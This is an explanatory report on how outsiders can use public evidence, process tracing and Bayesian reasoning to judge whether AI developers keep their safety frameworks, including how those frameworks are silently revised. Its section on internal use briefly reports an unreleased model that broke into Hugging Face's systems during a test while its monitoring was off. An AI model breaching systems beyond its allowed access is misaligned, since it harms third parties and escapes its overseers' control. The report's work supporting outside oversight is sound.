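# How outsiders judge from public evidence whether AI developers follow their safety frameworks

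## What safety frameworks promise and what outsiders can see

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. A model might cause mass harm by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks by itself or escaping its developer's control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such documents in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a safety framework by December 2025.

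Each company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests itself and decides what the results mean. Outsiders cannot watch most of this work, so they have to judge a company's adherence from public evidence. Adherence means doing what the framework says, however good or bad the framework is. The main public document is the system card, which some developers call a model card. It describes a model's capabilities, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it.

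### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. The developer names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it would call for action (the capability threshold), and promises to test its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must either add safeguards (such as refusal training, monitoring or restricted access) or stop.

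OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

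OpenAI went through these steps with its model Astra in the summer of 2026 and described them in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained it to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can halt a task, and limited access to the most advanced hacking functions. On 3 September it released Astra with a system card and a shorter *Safety overview*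 (2026).

The public record of this episode is unusually full, and nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can check that a system card appeared on release day. The release also depended on a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is much harder to check. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether 91.5% was sufficient.

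Some frameworks lack parts of this structure. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven covered elicitation, which is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability. If a company never committed to halting, outsiders cannot find that it broke its framework by continuing.

### The main frameworks in late 2026

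OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and added a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. Then, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. In September, it was still applying that framework's thresholds to Astra.

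Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the ninth version in under three years. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy prints plans and recommendations side by side in one table, so outsiders need to distinguish them to avoid holding Anthropic to recommendations it did not promise to follow.

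Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels. In the previous version, they covered misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

METR describes Meta's and xAI's frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and commits Meta to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* relies more on numerical test scores. It presents its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize", which leaves the company considerable discretion over whether to apply them.

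### How the promises became public and partly binding

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test models before release, with help from outside experts, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, but they did not yet agree to write safety frameworks.

In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, they promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below those thresholds. They also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing whether they follow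 their frameworks. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics signed in Seoul, but a year and a half later they were not on METR's list of companies with a framework.

California made some of these promises enforceable. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

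The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signing it is one way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. Meta declined to sign at the time, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | What becomes public | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A framework, and information on how the company carries it out, unless publication would add to the risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information | Further detail, for home governments and other trusted bodies, "as appropriate" |
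| SB 53 | The framework; any material change to it, with reasons, within 30 days; by the day of release, a report that summarises the risk assessments, their results, the part played by outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models; reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
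| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where these help to assess or reduce severe risks | The full framework and the full model reports |

Under the Californian law, a system card can serve as the report due at release, so a missing or late card may now break the law as well as custom. A developer may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why. It must publish the report only for models it makes available to others, not for those it keeps inside the company. Outsiders cannot use public records requests to obtain the summaries and incident reports that go to California's Office of Emergency Services, but from January 2027 the Office is to publish an anonymised, aggregated digest of incidents each year.

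The penalty for breaking the law is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The frameworks that outsiders know best may not be the ones with legal force. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and uses the *Preparedness Framework* to describe its own approach, including practices that exceed the law's requirements. Anthropic describes its best-known framework as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Either company might therefore breach its best-known framework without breaching the one the law obliges it to follow, although a misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be unlawful.

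### Adherence, adequacy and safety

Public arguments about AI developers often confuse whether a developer followed its framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the model is safe. A developer that publishes a required report two weeks late has broken its promise even if the model is harmless. Another may carry out every test it promised and still release a model with a dangerous ability that the tests missed. When OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development* that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework, it made a concession about the framework's adequacy without admitting a breach.

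SB 53 mainly concerns adherence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify what they claim. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the law does not make developers liable for what others later do with their models. A modest or vague framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one, so a clean record may reflect low promises, and a company that promises more risks more penalties. Adherence is still worth judging separately because outsiders can hold a company to its own words without first settling how dangerous the technology is.

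### The traces and the people who read them

Outsiders infer what a developer did from public signs, or traces. Many traces are documents. A reader can compare a system card with the framework to look for tests that the developer promised but did not report. A reader can also compare successive versions of the framework, since companies have sometimes changed the text without saying so. Anthropic keeps a dated public log of changes to its framework, and OpenAI has promised one for its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Dates are also traces, especially the gap between a model's release and the publication of its safety report.

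Watchdogs do much of this reading. They are independent groups or individuals who check developers' conduct against their promises. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, tracks companies' commitments and the edits they make to them. It made the first public allegation under SB 53, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On the website AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman collected and scored the leading companies' safety practices. Neither the Midas Project nor AI Lab Watch can require companies to hand over documents.

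Academic and independent researchers can test a model once it is on sale, which tells them something about its safeguards but less about the developer's pre-release tests. Outside evaluators see more, on terms that the developer sets or negotiates. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced an arrangement for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Journalists report leaks, departures and reorganisations, but their reports can be hard to confirm or refute. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays both a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July and the company's reply that the team remains.

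Much of a framework's operation leaves no public trace. Outsiders do not see how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, how many times they ran a test before reporting it, or what happened with checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. They also do not see what an internal safety committee advised before a release, or whether anyone overruled it. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include commitments to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. If no one has yet tried to steal the weights, outsiders cannot tell whether the protection is good or poor. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity in the company and to have AI search them for threats. The public will know only what Anthropic and its reviewers choose to publish about those logs.

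Internal use is the largest of these gaps, because models can do harm before outsiders know they exist. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had not been running its monitoring on the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The model was unreleased, so it had no system card where outsiders might have noticed the omission.

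## Turning a commitment into a question public evidence can answer

An outsider checking whether a developer followed its framework does best to start with a single commitment. The outsider writes down what would be visible if the developer kept the commitment and what would be visible if it didn't, then lists the innocent explanations for each sign that looks bad. Doing this before looking at the evidence helps, because someone who starts from a suspicious fact can usually find a commitment it seems to breach.

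A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score poorly on a test of biological weapons knowledge because it declines to answer, which hides what it knows. The *Preparedness Framework* therefore describes OpenAI's tests as using a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". If OpenAI followed this commitment for a given model, the system card would probably describe such a version or report its scores. If it did not, the card might give scores only for the released model. But the card might also mention no special version because the testers used one and left out the detail, or because the released model rarely refuses the questions in that test. An outsider should next look for a refusal rate reported for the same test, which would help to separate these possibilities.

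Some promises are worded so that they are almost impossible to break. OpenAI promises to have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities if it deems that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It could therefore release a model without outside tests and still keep the promise. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for a newly released model if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. An outsider can argue that Anthropic judged this badly, but that would not show that it broke the promise.

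### How visible each kind of commitment is

Commitments to publish are the easiest to check. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months", assessing the dangers from all its publicly available models and some of its internal ones. Anyone can check whether it meets that schedule by comparing the dates of consecutive reports.

Even a commitment to publish can be hard to check if its deadline runs from an event outsiders cannot see. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. The date of that determination is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic met the deadline. Similarly, OpenAI commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to publishing material changes "within 30 days of the update", but outsiders depend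 on OpenAI for the date of the update.

Outsiders can tell whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold if the developer publishes both the threshold and the measurement to compare with it. One of OpenAI's tests for a Critical level of self-improvement is whether a model brings about a generation's worth of progress in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Release dates are public, but an outsider would also need to know what counts as a generation (OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3) and how much of the speed-up came from the model rather than from extra staff or computing power.

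The frameworks omit many of the numerical thresholds that matter. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its framework does not list them. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), since replaced by version 3.1, describes "alert thresholds" as a warning that a model may soon reach a critical capability level, but gives no scores for them. xAI once published a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty, but its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June, has no numerical threshold.

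Outsiders can learn how a developer tests its models only through reports, usually the developer's own. OpenAI says that it tests models with refusals removed and with the "best presently-available scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. An outsider who reads that OpenAI used a scaffold still cannot tell whether a better one existed. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding them without the company's disclosure.

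Outsiders can't see most of a developer's internal decisions, security measures or use of resources. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" if a model reaches a Critical threshold before the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Outsiders can look for a published standard, but they have only the company's word for when work on a model stopped. xAI promises to maintain a "documented Security Goal" naming the kinds of attacker it defends against, and to review it at least once a year. The public would see no difference if it did neither. Anthropic makes one of its officers responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" to its framework, and even an insider might struggle to say what would count as a breach.

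Developers can make hidden commitments easier to check by letting more people see the work. Anthropic commits to sharing each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so many people could recognize a misleading public version. It also plans to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, but the clause does not require it to publish the result.

### How much a trace should change the verdict

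Once the outsider has listed the expected signs, the likelihood ratio measures how much each one matters as evidence. It is the probability of seeing the sign if the developer broke the commitment, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer kept the commitment. A ratio of 1 means the sign is equally likely either way, so seeing it should not change the outsider's judgment.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer broke a commitment, or odds of 1 to 4. The outsider then finds a trace that would appear in 80% of breaches and 20% of cases of adherence. The trace is four times as likely under a breach as under adherence, so the outsider multiplies the odds by 4. This gives odds of 4 to 4, or a 50% chance of a breach.

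The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 imaginary cases. In 20 of them the developer broke the commitment, and 16 of those show the trace. In the other 80 the developer kept it, and 16 of those also show the trace. A developer that leaves the trace is therefore only 50% likely to have committed a breach, even though 80% of breaches leave it, because so many more developers kept the commitment. Of the 68 cases without the trace, 4 are breaches, or about 6%.

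The starting figure matters a lot. An outsider who began at 5% would reach only about 17% after seeing the same trace. Ideally the starting figure would come from how often developers have broken similar commitments, but the record is short and mostly contains breaches that somebody noticed or admitted.

Political scientists use this arithmetic in process tracing, the study of evidence from within a single case to decide between explanations of it. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, shows that scholars can also check their own reasoning by working backwards from a change in confidence. A scholar who moves from 40% to 95% confidence in an explanation has treated the evidence as just over 28 times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false. An outsider who began 20% sure of a breach and is now 95% sure has implicitly treated the evidence as 76 times as likely if there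 was a breach as if there wasn't. Little public evidence is that strong, so the outsider has probably either overrated it or was more than 20% sure to begin with.

Bennett also points out that evidence which fits an explanation can make it less likely, if the evidence fits a rival explanation even better. Anthropic's disclosure of its late tests may be an example. The disclosure proves those lapses, and it fits the suspicion that Anthropic hid others. But it may better fit the explanation that Anthropic checks itself and reports what it finds. If so, the disclosure should slightly lower the suspicion of hidden breaches.

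### Reports that share a source

If two traces are independent, their ratios multiply. With the same starting odds of 1 to 4, two such traces with a ratio of 4 each would give odds of 16 to 4, or an 80% chance of a breach.

Now suppose the traces are two newspaper articles alleging that a developer skipped a test, and the second merely repeats the first. Once the first article exists, the second is equally likely to appear whether or not the allegation is true, so its ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%. Bennett's general rule is that a piece of evidence wholly determined by another has no additional power. Multiplying the two ratios would count one source twice and make someone fairly confident in an allegation that has only an even chance of being true.

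Partial dependence is more common and harder to handle. If two reporters separately interview the same former employee, the second interview makes it less likely that the first reporter misunderstood, but it is little evidence of whether the employee was right. The ratio for the second article should be based on how likely it was to appear given that the first already had. That ratio will usually fall between 1 and the ratio the article would have on its own. A company's system card and its blog post about the same tests need similar treatment, since both may draw on one internal document.

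Independent traces can add up even when each is weak. Three traces, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, would together raise a 20% chance of a breach to about 67%. The outsider must also count evidence against a breach, including the absence of signs that a breach would be expected to leave, because counting only suspicious facts would eventually make every developer look guilty.

### Four tests from process tracing

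Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts evidence into four kinds of test, based on the certainty and uniqueness of a theory's predictions. Certainty is how firmly the theory predicts an outcome, and uniqueness is how few other explanations predict the same outcome. Here, the theory is that the developer broke a commitment, and the other explanations are the innocent ones on the outsider's list.

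A straw in the wind has little of either quality. In Van Evera's example, if Hitler ordered the Holocaust, some written record of the order should probably exist. No such record exists, yet historians agree that he ordered it. A safety researcher's resignation soon after a release is a trace of this kind, because researchers leave for many reasons and most breaches would not cause anyone to resign.

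A hoop test has high certainty but no uniqueness. For example, someone accused of murder is innocent if they were out of the state on the day of the murder, but being in the state proves very little. For a developer, the equivalent test is whether the commitment was in force on the day of the alleged breach. A copy of the framework from that date rules out a breach if it lacks the commitment, but if it contains the commitment, it shows only that a breach was possible.

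A smoking gun works the other way round. A suspect seen holding one moments after a shooting is very probably guilty, but most murderers are never seen like that. A developer's own admission, such as Anthropic's disclosure of its late tests, is the same kind of evidence. Companies rarely confess to breaches they did not commit, but a company that has admitted nothing may still have breached its framework.

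A doubly decisive test can either confirm or refute a claim, as when a bank's security camera records the robbers' faces. A report's publication date can be such a test if the developer promised the report by a fixed day. Van Evera warns that these tests are rare and that most predictions are "straws in the wind", which give only weak evidence either way. Outsiders can hope to find doubly decisive tests mainly in commitments to publish.

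The table gives invented but plausible figures for each trace, starting every time from a 20% chance of a breach.

| Test | Trace | Seen if broken | Seen if not broken | Chance of breach if seen | Chance if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A safety researcher resigns | 30% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| Hoop | The commitment was in force that day | 99% | 60% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Smoking gun | The developer admits the breach | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
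| Doubly decisive | The report's date is past the deadline | 98% | 2% | 92% | 0.5% |

None of these figures reaches 0% or 100%. In *Process Tracing and Causal Inference* (2010), Bennett called passing a hoop test necessary for an explanation to survive and passing a smoking-gun test sufficient to confirm it. In 2014 he withdrew this wording as misleading, because some evidence is always out of reach and observers make mistakes. For instance, a web page may carry the wrong date, or a company may have published its report at an address where nobody looked. The names of the four tests therefore mark regions on a continuous scale.

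Disputes about evidence are often disputes about certainty or uniqueness. Van Evera describes an argument over whether American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines from Spain. Their diaries and letters mention no conspiracy. Some historians conclude that there was none, while others reply that good conspirators leave no records. The two sides disagree about how likely a real conspiracy was to leave written evidence. People have the same kind of disagreement when they argue over whether the absence of leaks shows that an AI developer followed its safety framework. They would get further by first settling how many employees would have known of a breach and how free those employees were to speak.

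### Are the probabilities invented?

One objection is that nobody knows whether a given trace appears in 80% of breaches or in 40%. Doctors can take such figures from studies of many patients, but there are too few documented breaches of safety frameworks to calculate them. Bennett reports that the methodologists Beach and Pedersen consider putting numbers into process tracing impractical and think it gives a false sense of precision. He concedes that social scientists often have to start from subjective guesses, and he knew of no full-scale study that had used explicit probabilities throughout. In a later chapter on programme evaluation, he concluded that the explicit method "holds promise, but not yet proof" of improving results.

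He replies that people who avoid numbers make the same assumptions without showing them. A watchdog that calls a trace damning has assumed that innocent developers rarely leave it. If the watchdog writes down that 20% of innocent developers would leave it, the developer can answer that half the industry does so for harmless reasons, and the two sides have a specific disagreement to investigate.

The objection is a good reason not to publish a verdict such as "a 63% chance of a breach", but a weaker reason not to use a range. Suppose the outsider in the earlier example is unsure whether 10% or 40% of developers who keep the commitment would leave the trace. The ratio is then between 2 and 8, and the chance of a breach is between 33% and 67%. That range is too wide to support an accusation, but it shows that the outsider needs to find out how often developers who keep the commitment leave the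 trace.

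## Finding out which version of the framework applied

An outsider should first check whether the commitment was in force on the day of the alleged breach, because the allegation fails if it was not. Developers revise their frameworks often, so the version on a company's website today may differ from the one that applied when it released a model.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a round of tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in version 2.0, published in October 2024. Someone who checked the late round against version 2.0 would not see that Anthropic had missed the deadline that applied at the time.

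Outsiders can just as easily make the mistake of holding a company to a promise it has withdrawn. At the end of 2025, xAI's framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI dropped that limit in June 2026, so it applies to a model released in January 2026 but not to one released that July.

### Recovering an earlier text

Outsiders can start with the developer's own version history. Anthropic's policy page links to every version since 2023 with its effective date, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4 as current. Anthropic also publishes a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion, for most of its revisions. Company announcements are less reliable. Google DeepMind issued a press release for each version of its framework except 3.1, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,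 so anyone relying on press releases would have kept applying version 3.0 after 17 April 2026.

Version numbers can mislead too, because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its name. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found nine such replacements. Most were trivial, such as a corrected spelling of a contributor's surname, but Meta's changed what its framework covered. Meta published version 1.1 in February 2025 and by late March had replaced it with a different file under the same version number. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that equal but do not exceed the most capable existing ones.

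Web archives help catch these replacements. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of web pages, and if two copies differ, the company made the change between those dates. If it also released a model in that interval, the copies can't show which text applied. More frequent copies shorten this interval. Open Terms Archive, a public project, for example, checks the policies of 12 generative AI services twice a day.

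An outsider who has found the right file should record its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code, so anyone with the hash can confirm that they are reading the same file. They can't tell from the hash whether a difference matters. Microsoft's replacement file, for instance, mainly fixed garbled words.

The Watchtower, the Midas Project's public log of edits, includes changes the companies did not announce and can alert outsiders to changes nobody was looking for. Zhu used such trackers only to find candidate versions, then confirmed each one from the developer's own pages or archived copies. Anyone citing the log in an accusation should do the same and read both versions.

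Even with a perfect archive, outsiders may not be able to see the version that applies when a model is released, because SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change. Anthropic avoids this problem for its voluntary policy by promising to publish each new version on or before its effective date.

### How much developers say about their own revisions

Comparing two long versions of a framework side by side is slow, so a reader may rely on the developer's changelog instead. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much that reader would miss. The study collects 43 versions from the twelve developers that have published frameworks, including files that were replaced under the same name. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

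Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding the wording is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision alone. A change was "announced" if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partly announced" if the developer mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what had happened to it, and "silent" otherwise.

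The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 252 out of 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 out of 392, or 30%.

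| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
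| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, the one without a press release, has the lowest rates in the table. It itemises six changes, but so does Microsoft's document, which has the highest rates. The strict rate was 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for narrative ones, a difference that could be chance. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate tended to be lower where the developer listed more separate items, and the length of the account made less difference. Eight pairs are too few to be sure of either pattern.

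Redlines are more complete than written summaries because they show every edit. Zhu checked one in full, for Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1. It marked all five material changes, two of which Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly announce. But readers still have to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the policy.

An outsider can use these figures to estimate how far to trust a changelog. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer materially changed a particular commitment, then finds no clear announcement of a change. If 64% of material changes are not clearly announced, the chance falls only to about 39%. Finding no mention at all would lower it to about 23%.

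### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind partly announced a change to its framework in September 2025. In version 2.0, one threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, it covers a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In the announcement, the company said it had sharpened its definitions of such thresholds.

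Zhu classes the change as a weakening because it removes the numerical benchmark. Google could answer that "e.g. 2x" was only an example, and under Zhu's own rules, removing an illustrative list introduced by "e.g." isn't a material change. The other two edits are harder to dismiss. "Historical rates" could refer to almost any period, and without "can", a model able to double the pace of AI research doesn't reach the threshold until someone has used it to do so. An outsider assessing such a model needs to know which version applied, and could not have learned this from the announcement.

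In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party testing, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

### Do companies hide the changes that weaken their promises?

Zhu traced 306 material changes back to an earlier commitment. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a list of recommendations. Developers also added 173 commitments, and if these are counted as material changes too, the 230 make up 48% of the total.

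Developers also described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, though they mentioned both about equally often. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and suggests that the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures.

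Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, did much of the coding and all of the independent re-coding, and no second person checked the results. The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed less on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. On that question, two further Claude models had agreement scores with Zhu of only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The lenient rate depends heavily on these judgements, and it fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, so it is safer to cite. There is no comparison with other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

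### Anthropic's two frameworks

An outsider may have to find the right version of each of two documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to comply with the law and kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. OpenAI later made a similar split, while Google DeepMind has kept a single framework.

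In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the Midas Project's objection to this arrangement. The detailed commitments are in the voluntary policy, while the binding framework is much less detailed and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic met the binding framework's requirements, because Anthropic designed them to be easy to comply with. Anthropic described that framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years, and said its voluntary policy could go beyond what the law requires.

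The binding text is also harder to recover. Anthropic has issued four versions of the compliance framework, and its changelog gives a date and a short description for each. But when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic's portal offered only the latest version, dated 24 July 2026. For a model released in April 2026, the version in force was 1.1, in which Anthropic had revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories. Outsiders can learn from the changelog that the tiers were revised, but they cannot check what the tiers were unless someone saved a copy.

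Commitments can also move between a developer's voluntary policy and its compliance framework. Zhu found that Anthropic removed its plans for security audits from version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and that its compliance framework contains a more general statement about independent reviews. Anthropic did not connect the two when it explained the revision. Someone who searched only the voluntary policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped the commitment entirely.

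### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision was its largest, and the only major revision since mid-2025 for which it published no redline. The revision replaced Anthropic's original promise to pause with a narrower promise to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Outsiders would struggle to check whether either condition holds, since both depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

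GovAI lists other changes. Anthropic moved protection against state theft of model weights from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers, which had required it to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold was for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In exchange, Anthropic took on the regular Risk Reports and a public *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whose goals it says are not hard commitments.

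Anthropic argued that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful developers, and it also gave reasons from its experience of running the policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. The higher levels might also require some security measures that no single company could achieve. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

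Gallagher classifies the revision as "changing the rules" and calls it a failure that current laws cannot address. In the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center for AI Safety describes it as part of a trend in which companies weaken their commitments as profit incentives grow. GovAI's writers disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections and that the old policy had an escape clause. In version 1.0 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from version 2.0 it let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also concede that many people understood the pause as a firm promise and that Anthropic did not correct them.

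Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the revision to same-day news that the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted access to Claude. The timing is weak evidence of a link. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one of the goals published with the new policy is dated 19 February, five days earlier, so at least part of the package predates the news, though it may not predate the pressure.

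Anthropic publicly explained the change that caused the argument. The unannounced changes were smaller, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### When a company changes the rule first

A company that withdraws a promise and then does what the promise ruled out has not breached its framework. Anthropic always described its policy as open to revision, and it could not breach a clause after removing it on 24 February 2026. But changing a rule does not undo an earlier breach, so the tests Anthropic finished three days late remained a lapse even after it lengthened the testing interval.

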